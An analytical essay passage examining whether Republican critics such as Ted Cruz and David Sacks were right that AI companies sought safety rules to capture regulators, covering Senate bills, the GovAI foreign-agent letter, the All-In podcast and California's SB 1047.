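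Some executives, including Altman, had described their own technology as dangerous. Cruz argued that they were exaggerating, saying that the existential dangers were "all theoretical" and that nobody had seen such damage. Nobody had in 2024, but that would be true of any future catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether the warnings were exaggerated. Cruz's argument also doesn't explain why people with no AI company to protect, such as Geoffrey Hinton after he left Google, gave the same warning. Cruz himself accepted that some risks, such as cybersecurity, were worth guarding against now.

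### Former employees and paid fellows

Cruz did not name any former employees. His claim resembles a Politico story from the previous October, but that story was about people whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and described the organisation as tied to OpenAI and Anthropic.

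The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year posts in government or at think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* reports that Open Philanthropy was also an early backer of OpenAI.

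That connection is a fair reason to ask whose interests the fellows had in mind. But a foundation that pays a biologist to work for a senator may have a strong view about AI risk and want Congress to share it, whereas a company that sends its former staff to write the rules that govern it would want rules that suit its products. Conservative coverage did not always present the fellows as a corporate scheme. The Daily Caller News Foundation attributed them to a "left-wing billionaire-backed philanthropic organization".

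Companies did pay directly for some congressional staff. The American Association for the Advancement of Science ran a programme that placed AI specialists in Congress. The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* reports that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of its budget, and foundations, nonprofits and individual donors supplied the rest. Politico noted that the association's other technology programmes relied mostly on federal or foundation money. This is closer to what Cruz described, although being paid partly by a company is not the same as having worked for one. The sponsors also disagreed about regulation, with IBM and Nvidia lobbying against strict rules.

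A few people did move between labs and government. Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute in April 2024. He had left OpenAI three years earlier and founded a research nonprofit, so it would be a stretch to say that OpenAI placed him. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025 after leaving government. Her move fits one part of Cruz's July 11 remarks, his complaint about officials who hoped for jobs at the companies they dealt with. Two cases are a reason to have conflict-of-interest rules, but they are far from enough to show that such moves happened "systematically".

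Republicans continued to pursue the subject. A long AI bill from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes a section on "certifications and audits of temporary fellows". Requiring fellows to disclose who pays them would be sensible whichever explanation is right.

### The ten AI bills of July 31

Cruz was speaking at a markup, a meeting where a committee amends and votes on bills. The committee approved ten AI bills that day. The table combines the summaries in DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) and Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024).

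| Bill | Republican sponsors | What it would do | Binding duties on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Young, Blackburn, Wicker | Put the AI Safety Institute into law, to write voluntary standards and test models | None |
| VET AI Act | Capito | Write voluntary guidelines for checking AI systems, including by outside parties | None |
| Promoting US Leadership in Standards Act | Blackburn | Help American companies take part in setting technical standards | None |
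| TEST AI Act | Thune, Blackburn | Build government facilities for testing AI | None |
| CREATE AI Act | Young | Give researchers and students shared computing power | None |
| NSF AI Education Act | Moran | Fund scholarships and research | None |
| Small Business AI Training Act | Moran | Produce training materials | None |
| AI Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act | Young | Inform the public about AI | None |
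| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Thune, Wicker, Capito, Lummis | Require reports on AI used for important decisions | On organisations that use AI systems and on developers |
| Take It Down Act | Cruz | Ban publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes | On social media platforms |

All ten bills had a Republican sponsor. Eight imposed no duties on companies, so they could hardly have raised a startup's costs. Cruz, who had referred to "supposedly optional best practices" on July 11, might reply that voluntary standards tend to become compulsory. It is reasonable to fear that this would happen with the AI Safety Institute's standards, but that is a prediction.

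The bill by John Thune of South Dakota would change substantive law, although Mintz concluded that only the Take It Down Act would. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), as the committee amended Thune's bill, would require organisations to report to the Commerce Department before using AI to decide who gets housing, a job, credit or insurance in a way that posed a significant risk, and every year afterwards. Organisations using risky systems in critical infrastructure or criminal justice would have to assess the dangers at least 30 days before release. Developers would have to give these organisations the information they needed, such as the size and sources of the training data and any known risks. The bill did not create a licensing system, because the department could not block a release over the contents of a risk assessment.

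Cruz's worry about small firms is partly justified. The duties depend on what a system does, not on the company's size, so a new firm selling hiring software could have to file reports, while the large company that built the underlying model would mostly supply documents. The original bill also had a rule about telling users of AI-generated content, but it exempted many small websites. The amended version narrowed that rule to community forums but dropped the exemption. Another section called for testing standards and an advisory committee of up to 15 people, including some from AI companies, which would have given incumbents a way to influence the standards.

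But this bill does not fit the rest of Cruz's account. It regulates credit decisions and power grids, whereas Cruz said companies were inventing an existential danger. Its lead sponsor was a conservative Republican, and the Office of Sen. John Thune (2024) presented it as a way to set "basic rules of the road" and "limit government intervention". Cruz did not name any former company employee who had worked on it or any of the other nine bills.

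He was right that the industry applauded. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, welcomed the committee's work the same day. The Center for AI Policy, a safety group, also praised four of the bills, including Thune's, in *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024). The industry's support is weak evidence of capture, because a company that wants light regulation has good reason to welcome voluntary standards and public research money.

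Cruz offered amendments to remove the AI Safety Institute from the Future of AI Innovation Act and to stop the president from regulating AI without an act of Congress. The Senate Commerce Committee rejected them, mostly along party lines. The CREATE AI Act was the only AI bill that needed a recorded vote, and it passed 19 to 7, according to the committee's *Executive Session* (2024). It would have given people outside the big companies access to computing power, one of the main things newcomers lack and incumbents have, so anyone worried about incumbents had more reason to support the bill than to oppose it.

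Afterwards, Cruz said he would oppose the bills on the Senate floor unless their sponsors changed them, as FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024) reported. Thune's bill reached the Senate's calendar that December but went no further. Cruz's Take It Down Act, which became law in 2025, requires platforms to set up a process for removing images. Fixed costs like this burden small companies more, but Cruz judged that the harm to victims justified the requirement.

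### The inquiry into foreign influence

After the 2024 election, Cruz gave a different explanation for AI rules. In a November 21 letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he asked whether the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or organisation to register with the Justice Department.

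GovAI was hosting a conference on frontier AI safety in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute. It had also commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied officials in Washington. Cruz said most of its officers and directors were foreign citizens, and that its American branch was "merely a shell subsidiary" with a virtual office. Anticipating the defence that GovAI does academic research, he noted that the exemption for scholars covers only those who do nothing political.

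Cruz's argument is weakest on whom GovAI was working for. He called it the "principal of a foreign agent", but the act requires the agent to register, not the principal. He mentioned research collaborations with the British institute but did not allege that the British government directed or paid for GovAI's work. He might have argued more convincingly that the American branch was acting for its British parent.

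The letter is also difficult to reconcile with what Cruz had said in July, when he accused AI companies of placing people in government to obtain rules that would protect them. In November, he described the companies as victims of regulation, saying that foreigners and "the radical left" were trying to "impose these radical regulations on American companies". He also said that GovAI seemed to focus on "left-wing social policy", because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI, and he warned that European rules would bring censorship. None of these later claims describes regulatory capture, which requires an industry that seeks the rules.

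GovAI said it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to *Senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence on AI policy* (Coulter, 2024). Cruz had asked for documents by December 12. The Justice Department did not immediately tell FedScoop whether it would answer him (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*), and no public action against GovAI appears to have followed. In 2025, under Trump, the department limited criminal cases under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage" and told the unit that enforces the act to concentrate on civil cases and guidance, according to Saul Ewing's *2025 FARA Report* (2026). A conference on safety frameworks was an unlikely target under that policy.

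Republicans revived the foreign-influence charge in 2026 against different people. Fox News reported that Senator Tom Cotton had linked groups protesting against data centres to China and asked the Justice Department to investigate them. A July letter from the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026), signed by six House Republicans, made a similar request. The first source it cites is a report on Chinese influence operations by OpenAI, one of the AI companies that Cruz had accused two years earlier of manipulating the government.

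### Thierer's case against licensing

Opponents of AI licensing can argue against it without alleging a conspiracy. In his June testimony to the Joint Economic Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, Thierer (2024) objected to making innovators get a "permission slip" from government. He wanted a moratorium, which he called a "learning period", and thought that without one, early overregulation could devastate smaller AI firms and open-source developers.

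Thierer blamed lawmakers who were frightened by "far-fetched hypotheticals and dystopian sci-fi plots", but did not accuse large companies of frightening them on purpose. His argument therefore does not depend on OpenAI's motives, because a licence could delay a startup even if its sponsors meant well. The Heritage Foundation, a larger conservative think tank, later made that accusation in an article on California's SB 1047.

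Thierer cited as precedents a 1998 law that stopped certain taxes on the internet and a 2004 law that limited federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight. Both were much narrower than a general pause on AI rules. He did not want to suspend existing law, and he accepted that states should keep some authority over education, insurance and policing. But he did not estimate what a licence would cost a small firm or consider a licence only for the largest models. The moratorium's block on open-ended liability would also protect OpenAI and Google, which have more to lose in court than a startup does.

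Thierer cited research from Open Philanthropy, which also funded the Horizon fellows, to show how much growth AI might bring. Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk starts from the belief that AI could be extraordinarily powerful. Cruz treated that belief as corporate hype, but Thierer's own argument depended on a version of it.

### Hawley, Romney and the Republicans who wanted oversight

At Altman's 2023 hearing, Hawley warned that agencies get captured and said he preferred to let people sue. Three weeks later he published five principles for AI legislation. Akin Gump's *Senate Republican Introduces Legislation on AI Guiding Principles* (2023) lists a licensing system for companies working on generative models as one of them. That September he and Blumenthal released the framework that Microsoft's president praised. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the framework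 called for licensing by an independent body, legal accountability for harm, and protections for consumers and children.

The Center for AI Policy, which supported the framework, said it would have required licences for models like GPT-4. Altman had wanted licences only for more capable future models. Hawley, a Republican who distrusted the technology companies, was therefore proposing a stricter rule than Altman's, which Republicans later cited as evidence of OpenAI's scheme. Microsoft's approval shows that a large company could accept the framework, but Hawley had no obvious reason to favour Microsoft.

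In April 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas joined Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King in proposing a plan limited to frontier AI. The plan would have put the hardware, development and release of frontier models under federal oversight to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office. Moran sat on the same committee as Cruz, Vance and Schmitt, and his support makes it harder to treat concern about extreme risks in 2024 as a project of the left or of Silicon Valley.

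Neither framework became law, but in 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems for government testing before release, with penalties for refusing. The tests would check whether the systems could be used as weapons or escape human control, according to MacKenzie in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. Hawley also worked with Democrat Dick Durbin on a proposal to let people sue when AI products harm them. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that the two bills would set back American AI and the economy.

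In September 2025, Cruz proposed a bill to create a regulatory sandbox, in which companies could try out products under relaxed rules. "A regulatory sandbox is not a free pass," he said, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

Hawley, too, thought that AI companies had too much influence over Congress, but he accused them of using it to prevent rules. "They come in and they flood the zone," he told Quartz, which reported that technology companies including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025. That sum covers all their lobbying, so it overstates what they spent on AI. Congress had twice failed to pass a ban on state AI rules, and OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz were by then jointly funding a campaign for one.

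## David Sacks and the All-In podcast

David Sacks accused Altman of regulatory capture on a podcast in May 2023, and nineteen months later Trump chose him as the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. AI was one of many subjects that Vance and Cruz dealt with, but it became Sacks's job. He had been PayPal's first chief operating officer and then a venture investor, mainly through his firm Craft Ventures. He co-hosts the All-In podcast with fellow investors Chamath Palihapitiya, David Friedberg and Jason Calacanis.

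Little of Sacks's case against AI rules dates from 2024. He made the accusation in 2023 and developed it in 2025 and 2026, after Trump gave him a say in policy. In October 2024, Third Way wrote that he had "only spoken out occasionally on techno-political issues". In the election year he mattered more as a fundraiser and a host than for his arguments about AI.

### The hosts' disagreement in 2023

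The hosts of All-In disagreed about regulating AI. In an April 2023 episode, Palihapitiya wanted something like the Food and Drug Administration to oversee how companies develop and sell AI, and compared this to how governments regulate medicine and aviation. Sacks and Friedberg thought it was too early to regulate something that nobody yet understood, and feared that rules would slow American companies while other countries moved ahead. This account comes from Summify, which summarises podcasts by machine, so it is more reliable on who took which side than on their exact words.

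Sacks opposed an AI regulator a month before Altman asked the Senate for one, so OpenAI's request for licensing did not turn him against regulation. The accusation of capture gave him another reason to oppose it, which may be a good one.

The hosts returned to the subject on May 19, three days after Altman's testimony. The chapter list that All-In (2023) published for the episode shows about 15 minutes on "Sam Altman playing chess with regulators" and the prospects of open source, followed by a 22-minute chapter that begins with the "regulatory capture angle" and also compares AI to nuclear technology. All-In Podcast Summary's *All-In E129* (2023) quotes Sacks as saying that Altman "just went straight for the end game here, which is regulatory capture". That summary is also machine-made, so the wording may not be exact, but the quote fits the chapter titles.

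If the quotation is right, Sacks went further than Vance did at the Senate hearing a year later, because Sacks said what Altman's goal was. His evidence was Altman's testimony. Altman had asked for the rule, but he had also asked the senators to spare startups and open-source projects.

According to the same summary, Palihapitiya still supported "thoughtful oversight" and remarked that Silicon Valley was for once warier of a technology than Wall Street. He was a venture investor with much the same general interest in cheap models and easy market entry as Sacks, but he reached a different conclusion. An explanation of Sacks's opinion based entirely on his investments would therefore also have to account for Palihapitiya's.

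Friedberg objected on practical grounds that AI models were getting smaller and turning up everywhere, which made them harder to regulate. This complicates the capture theory, because a licence is valuable to its holder only if the government can stop others from operating without one. If small models spread freely, a licence would have given OpenAI very little protection. The government could try to suppress the small models too, as defenders of open source most feared, but Altman had not asked for that.

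The venture capitalist Bill Gurley also warned about regulatory capture in AI that September at the show's conference, the All-In Summit. He praised open source and called Meta's Llama 2 "super interesting". Fortune (2023) pointed out that venture capitalists might gain if the startups they fund can challenge the leading AI companies. One of the show's hosts cited the talk to Altman eight months later.

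When President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, Sacks objected on different grounds. In posts on X quoted by Goldman (2024), he called American politics and public finances "hopelessly broken" but said the country had one great asset, AI innovation driven by "a completely free and unregulated market for software development". He wrote that with the order, "that just ended."

In these posts Sacks blamed the government and did not mention OpenAI or any other incumbent. He greatly overstated what the order did, since it required a few developers to file reports and did not require anyone to get permission. He may have meant that reporting would lead to something worse, as many opponents of the order believed, but even then it was premature to say the free market had ended.

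### Altman's interview in May 2024

Altman came on the show in May 2024, so the hosts had a chance to put the charge to him directly. The transcript, *In conversation with Sam Altman*, does not label its speakers, so crediting Sacks with any particular remark about regulation would be unsafe. It does show how the podcast as a whole treated the accusation that year.

One host told Altman that critics thought OpenAI had the resources to lobby and "cozy up" to politicians, while startups could not deal with the resulting rules. Altman replied that he would be fine with a rule that covered only models trained on computers costing more than $10 billion, or even $100 billion. He did not think that would put "any regulatory burden on startups". Nobody asked who would set the figure or whether it might later fall.

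The exemption was much more generous than anything Altman had offered the Senate. In May 2024, $10 billion was far more than any company had spent on the computers for training one model, so the rule would not have covered any company at first, including OpenAI. As chips get cheaper, a compute threshold reaches smaller companies, but under a dollar limit a company could train ever more capable models without reaching it. That is good for startups but a weakness in a safety rule, and it is hard to see why a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would suggest such a limit.

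On All-In, Altman was also more specific about which capabilities worried him than he had been at the Senate hearing, where his examples included persuasion. He mentioned models that could improve themselves repeatedly, or design and deploy a biological weapon on their own. He wanted an international agency to make sure such models went through safety tests, and said he was not worried about models at the level of GPT-4 causing a catastrophe. That last remark also counts against the idea that he was exaggerating the danger of his product, GPT-4.

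Another host attacked the legislation then before California and Congress, saying that some of it would let government audit a model's code and parameters and would require official approval before release. (SB 1047, the best known of the California bills, required no licence.) Altman agreed that there were "a lot of crazy proposals out there" and said most of the California ones he had seen concerned him. He preferred an agency to detailed legislation because he thought anything Congress wrote down would be wrong within 12 months.

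Altman's reason is sensible, but anyone who fears capture should worry more about an agency than a statute. A company can lobby an agency out of public view every time it revises a standard, while a statute changes only when legislators vote again. The hosts did not raise this, although Hawley had made the point to Altman at the Senate hearing.

Altman compared the tests he wanted to those for a new aircraft. They would examine what a model does, not its inner workings. The host seemed to accept this and asked how to "get that to happen", because he feared that bad rules would lead to something "almost like a dark ages". One of the show's strongest complaints about AI legislation ended with Altman and the host close to agreeing that some safety testing made sense. Limiting tests to a model's behavior also suited large AI companies, as Amba Kak argued to the Senate two months later.

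The hosts had a stronger case when they asked about open source. One said that many people thought Llama 3, Meta's newest open-weight model, had nearly caught up with GPT-4, and asked how OpenAI could stay ahead. Altman said the company would have to build a good product at a good price, like any other business, and that he expected "lots of very capable models in the world". His answer doesn't rule out that he hoped for protection from Meta, since a chief executive would be unlikely to admit that on a podcast. But the question shows that OpenAI faced real commercial pressure by the spring of 2024, which gave it a possible motive for wanting limits on open models.

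A host also reminded Altman that OpenAI had started out saying AI was too important for one company to own, then decided it was too dangerous to publish. The host said the cynical view was that this was "a capitalistic move". Altman answered by describing how many people used the free version of ChatGPT. Free access benefits the public, but it doesn't explain why the danger required OpenAI to keep its models' parameters secret.

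Altman's own finances also came up. He said he wished he had taken shares in OpenAI so that he would never have to answer the question again, because people could not imagine that he did not need more money. He was describing a weakness in arguments from motive. Critics would have cited a large stake as the reason for his lobbying, and because he had none, they suspected a hidden one.

The part of the interview most relevant to AI safety advocates concerned Altman's dismissal the previous November. OpenAI's nonprofit board had fired him and removed Brockman as a director, and Altman was back within days. He told the hosts that he strongly disagreed with the board's decisions, but that he had "never once doubted their integrity or commitment" to the safe development of advanced AI. The dispute was not simply about safety, and Altman said the company had always had culture clashes. But some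 of the people at OpenAI who took the danger most seriously had tried to remove him, so they would be unlikely to join a scheme to protect his business.

### Sacks's part in the campaign

According to Third Way, Sacks supported Mitt Romney in 2012 and Hillary Clinton in 2016, and in the 2024 race he raised money for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and donated to Ron DeSantis before backing Trump. In May 2024 he said he preferred Trump's position on cryptocurrency to Biden's. In June he hosted a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco, and Trump gave All-In an interview. In July Sacks spoke at the Republican convention.

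By then, Sacks had taken clear positions on technology mostly where it involved speech. After Facebook and other platforms suspended Trump in January 2021, he published an essay called "The Speech Cartel". He also wanted to change Section 230, the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, so that social media companies could remove only content that the Constitution does not protect. That would have been a substantial new rule for technology companies, so he did not oppose regulation in principle. Third Way found that he had "no discernible stance" on antitrust law and Big Tech, although antitrust is the obvious tool against incumbents. Vance, by contrast, had praised Lina Khan and called for the breakup of Google.

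In February 2024, Trump called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", according to Third Way. Sacks and the other investors were supporting a candidate whose views on AI were unformed and, at that point, closer to those of the people they accused of exaggeration.

Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan*, traces Trump's alliance with Silicon Valley to the support of "podcasting venture capitalists". That seems to be how the accusers gained influence. They offered money and a large audience, and they brought the argument about regulatory capture with them.

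Trump announced Sacks's appointment in December 2024. Goldman noted at the time that Altman "might yet benefit" from the new adviser's wish to speed up AI development and loosen restrictions. Sacks was about to help remove the few strict rules that existed, so a benefit to Altman makes more sense if OpenAI, like most companies, did better with fewer rules than if its business plan had depended on strict ones.

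Sacks kept the White House post until March 2026, and afterwards chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The podcast remained part of his public role. Goldman's headline on the Washington event for the AI Action Plan in July 2025 called it "a surreal fusion of podcast and policy". That November, both founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who had complained in 2024 that Biden would not see them, interviewed Sacks on the firm's podcast about their own theory of regulatory capture. In the show notes, *David Sacks* (2025), a16z promised to expose "the regulatory capture playbook being pushed by certain AI companies" and called open source "America's secret weapon". The wording is the firm's, but by then Sacks was making the same charge against Anthropic.

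### The argument and its premises

In its mature form, Sacks's argument runs as follows:

1. People who warn about AI exaggerate the danger.
2. Exaggerated warnings lead governments to demand approval before a company can build or release a model.
3. Approval regimes protect the companies already in the lead.

Sacks has defended the first premise most openly. In September 2026 he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the public fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and suggested that people overestimate how likely AI is to harm them. But the danger can be real even if the public is panicking. Three months earlier, the Trump administration had itself restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 over security fears. Sacks had left his White House post by then, but the officials who imposed the restriction had no wish to help Anthropic and were not known for excessive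 caution about AI.

In 2025 Sacks also spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase echoes President Eisenhower's warning about the military-industrial complex, in which generals and arms makers both stood to gain from a large defence budget. It suggests that people who predict catastrophe form an industry with an income to protect, and some of them do earn a living from the subject. But safety nonprofits don't sell anything to OpenAI the way arms makers sold weapons to the military. An organisation that depends on public alarm for its grants has a reason to exaggerate, but no particular reason to want OpenAI to beat its competitors. Andreessen had blurred the same distinction in 2023, when he counted paid researchers as bootleggers.

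The second premise had not come true in the United States by the 2024 election. After a year and a half of prominent warnings, Congress had passed no licensing law, and Biden had ordered companies only to file reports. The closest thing to an approval regime came in 2026, when security fears led the Trump administration to restrict Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models. Fear can evidently lead to approval regimes, but the labs did not gain from these restrictions.

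The third premise is the most plausible, since Stigler thought industries want control over entry, but it still depends on whom the regime covers. OpenAI would have gained strong protection from a licence requirement for every chatbot, but hardly any from the $10 billion limit that Altman proposed to Sacks and his co-hosts.

The three premises also don't fully support Sacks's conclusion. An approval regime might protect the leading companies and still be worth having if the danger is serious, as with new medicines. If the danger is exaggerated, the people exaggerating it may be mistaken. Sacks needs evidence of intent to show that the companies had a plan, and none of the premises provides it.

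### Sacks's advice to slow down

By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were talking about pacing the development of frontier AI. Sacks responded on X that they were the frontier, so they could slow down whenever they liked. *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as telling them that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it".

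Sacks rejected the conditions. He told the companies to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process to replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products. In his view, liability and market pressure already disciplined the companies. He also questioned the independence of METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable AI models are.

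This is a clever challenge because it separates concern about AI from commercial advantage. A company that slows down and gets nothing for it is probably sincere, and one that first demands a protected market deserves suspicion. But a company that refuses the challenge isn't necessarily lying, because a lab that stops alone may only hand its lead to one that cares less about safety. Sacks replies that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop together. But Google DeepMind also trains frontier models, as do companies in China that no American agreement would bind.

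The word "agree" is also a problem, because Sacks himself called this kind of agreement a "cartel". If the two companies can lawfully agree not to build superintelligence, they don't need a waiver, and Sacks is right that they should stop asking for one. If they can't, he was inviting them to break the law while refusing to change it. Each company could legally decide on its own to slow down, but neither could then rely on the other to do the same.

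Sacks's point about approval and liability is stronger than the usual version of the accusation. American law already lets official approval block some lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that people injured by a medical device usually cannot sue under state law over its safety if the Food and Drug Administration approved it through its strictest process. If an AI company had that kind of protection, newcomers would have to wait for approval and injured people could not sue. However, Congress could require a licence without limiting companies' liability.

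Relying on liability also has problems, some of which should trouble Sacks in particular. Lawsuits threaten startups and open-weight developers more than a rich company with closed models. Strict liability would therefore favour OpenAI over the smaller, more open companies Sacks wants to protect, by the same reasoning he applies to licences. Thierer, who opposed licensing as firmly as Sacks did, also wanted to block open-ended liability.

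Courts also act after the harm is done. That works fairly well for a faulty product that injures a few customers, because the company expects to pay damages and takes care in advance. It works badly for a disaster so large that no company could pay for it, the kind AI safety advocates worry about most. Market pressure can also discourage caution, since customers reward the company that releases a better model first.

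Constantin argues that Europe reached the same conclusion as Sacks about liability in February 2025. From December 9, 2026, European law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless. But Europe is adding this liability to its regulation under the AI Act, whereas Sacks wants liability instead of an approval regime.

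### Sacks's own investments

Critics eventually raised the same question about Sacks that he had raised about Altman. In late 2025, five New York Times reporters examined hundreds of his investments, most made through Craft Ventures. According to Fortune (2025), their article concluded that he "has positioned himself to personally benefit" from his role in Washington. Sacks denied this.

All-In discussed the dispute in an episode that December. StationLM's *OpenAI's Code Red, Sacks vs New York Times, New Poverty Line?*, another machine-made summary, records the defence that Sacks had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of assets. If so, he gave up a great deal to take the job, which is some evidence that he did not take it for the money. But the size of the sale doesn't show whether he has a conflict of interest, which depends on what an official still owns and how his decisions affect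 its value.

The Times's conclusion doesn't show that Sacks favoured light regulation for financial gain. He had opposed an AI regulator since at least April 2023, long before he held a government post he could profit from. But he was already a venture investor then, so his views had matched his financial interests from the beginning.

Altman could only ask the government for rules, whereas Sacks advised the president on whether such rules should exist, after a career investing in the companies they might affect. Carpenter and Moss's idea of corrosive capture fits Sacks's situation better than it fits anything OpenAI obtained in Washington in 2023, though a critic would still have to prove both intent and harm to the public.

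## California's SB 1047 as a test of the accusation

If large AI companies want safety rules because the rules would hurt smaller rivals, they can be expected to support one that is about to become law. Congress never came close to passing a binding rule for frontier models in 2024, so companies could praise regulation in Washington without having to accept any. In California, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced such a rule, SB 1047, in February, and both houses had passed it by August 29. By then most of the companies and investors in the dispute had said publicly whether they wanted it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

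### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) put duties on developers of "covered models". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Executive Order 14110, and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. No existing model had reached the threshold when the Assembly voted in late August, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*.

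The cost test would have kept the bill from reaching smaller firms as computing got cheaper. A startup that could perform 10^26 operations for $20 million would have had no obligations under the bill. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar threshold, apart from yearly adjustments for inflation.

Many companies fine-tune an existing model by training it further on extra data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million doing so. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 would cost about $30 million, so the $10 million floor would start to matter only after computing prices had fallen by two-thirds.

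Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harm" and when it would shut the model down. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight, and other harms of similar gravity. The developer could decide the protocol's details but had to follow it, publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the attorney general on request.

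Under the bill, the developer had to test the model before release and take reasonable care to add safeguards, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The developer did not need the state's permission to train or release a model, so the bill was not a licensing scheme.

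Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking these safety rules. If a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could face civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The bill also barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who told the state that the company was breaking the rules, or that any model, covered or not, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

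Parts of the bill were meant to help small developers. It called for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but only if the state later funded it. The agency's regulations would have needed the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the AI industry and another for the open-source community. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so a shareholder in OpenAI or Google could not have taken the industry seat.

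### How the amendments changed it

In the spring, according to Wiener's *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), the bill covered models trained with 10^26 operations "or those with similar capabilities". That wording could have covered a small company that matched a frontier model cheaply, and in early June Wiener replaced it with the $100 million floor. The table compares the June version, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed it, with the final text. Most of the later changes came in August. Calvin explains them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

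| Provision | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Same |
| Fine-tuned models covered | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, at any cost | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Standard for preventing critical harm | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Shutdown | All covered models, plus modified copies the developer controlled | Only models and copies the developer controlled |
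| Lying in a safety certification | Perjury | No new criminal penalty |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Existing state agency under a nine-member board |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Apart from the earlier audits and a new duty to publish safety protocols, the August amendments mostly eased the bill's requirements. They also removed a pricing rule that might have restrained large companies. The June version required developers who sold access to covered models, and operators of large computing clusters, to publish uniform prices, and barred them from anticompetitive conduct in setting those prices. Calvin attributes the removal to feedback from both startups and larger companies.

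### Heritage's argument

The Heritage Foundation's *California’s Gift to Big Tech* (2024), a June 12 article first published in Compact magazine, made the accusation against SB 1047, arguing that the bill would "help powerful firms stifle competition". Heritage was responding to the bill as amended in early June, and acknowledged the new $100 million floor but thought it did too little. It argued that the reporting requirements would still burden "developers with meager resources", that the Frontier Model Division could demand compliance from companies of any size, and that small companies would find it nearly impossible to compete.

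In both points, Heritage ignored the spending threshold it had just described. A developer that spends $100 million on computing for one model doesn't have meager resources, and the division's rules for developers applied only to those with covered models. Heritage had a stronger case against the spring version, whose standard of similar performance it called vague and expansive.

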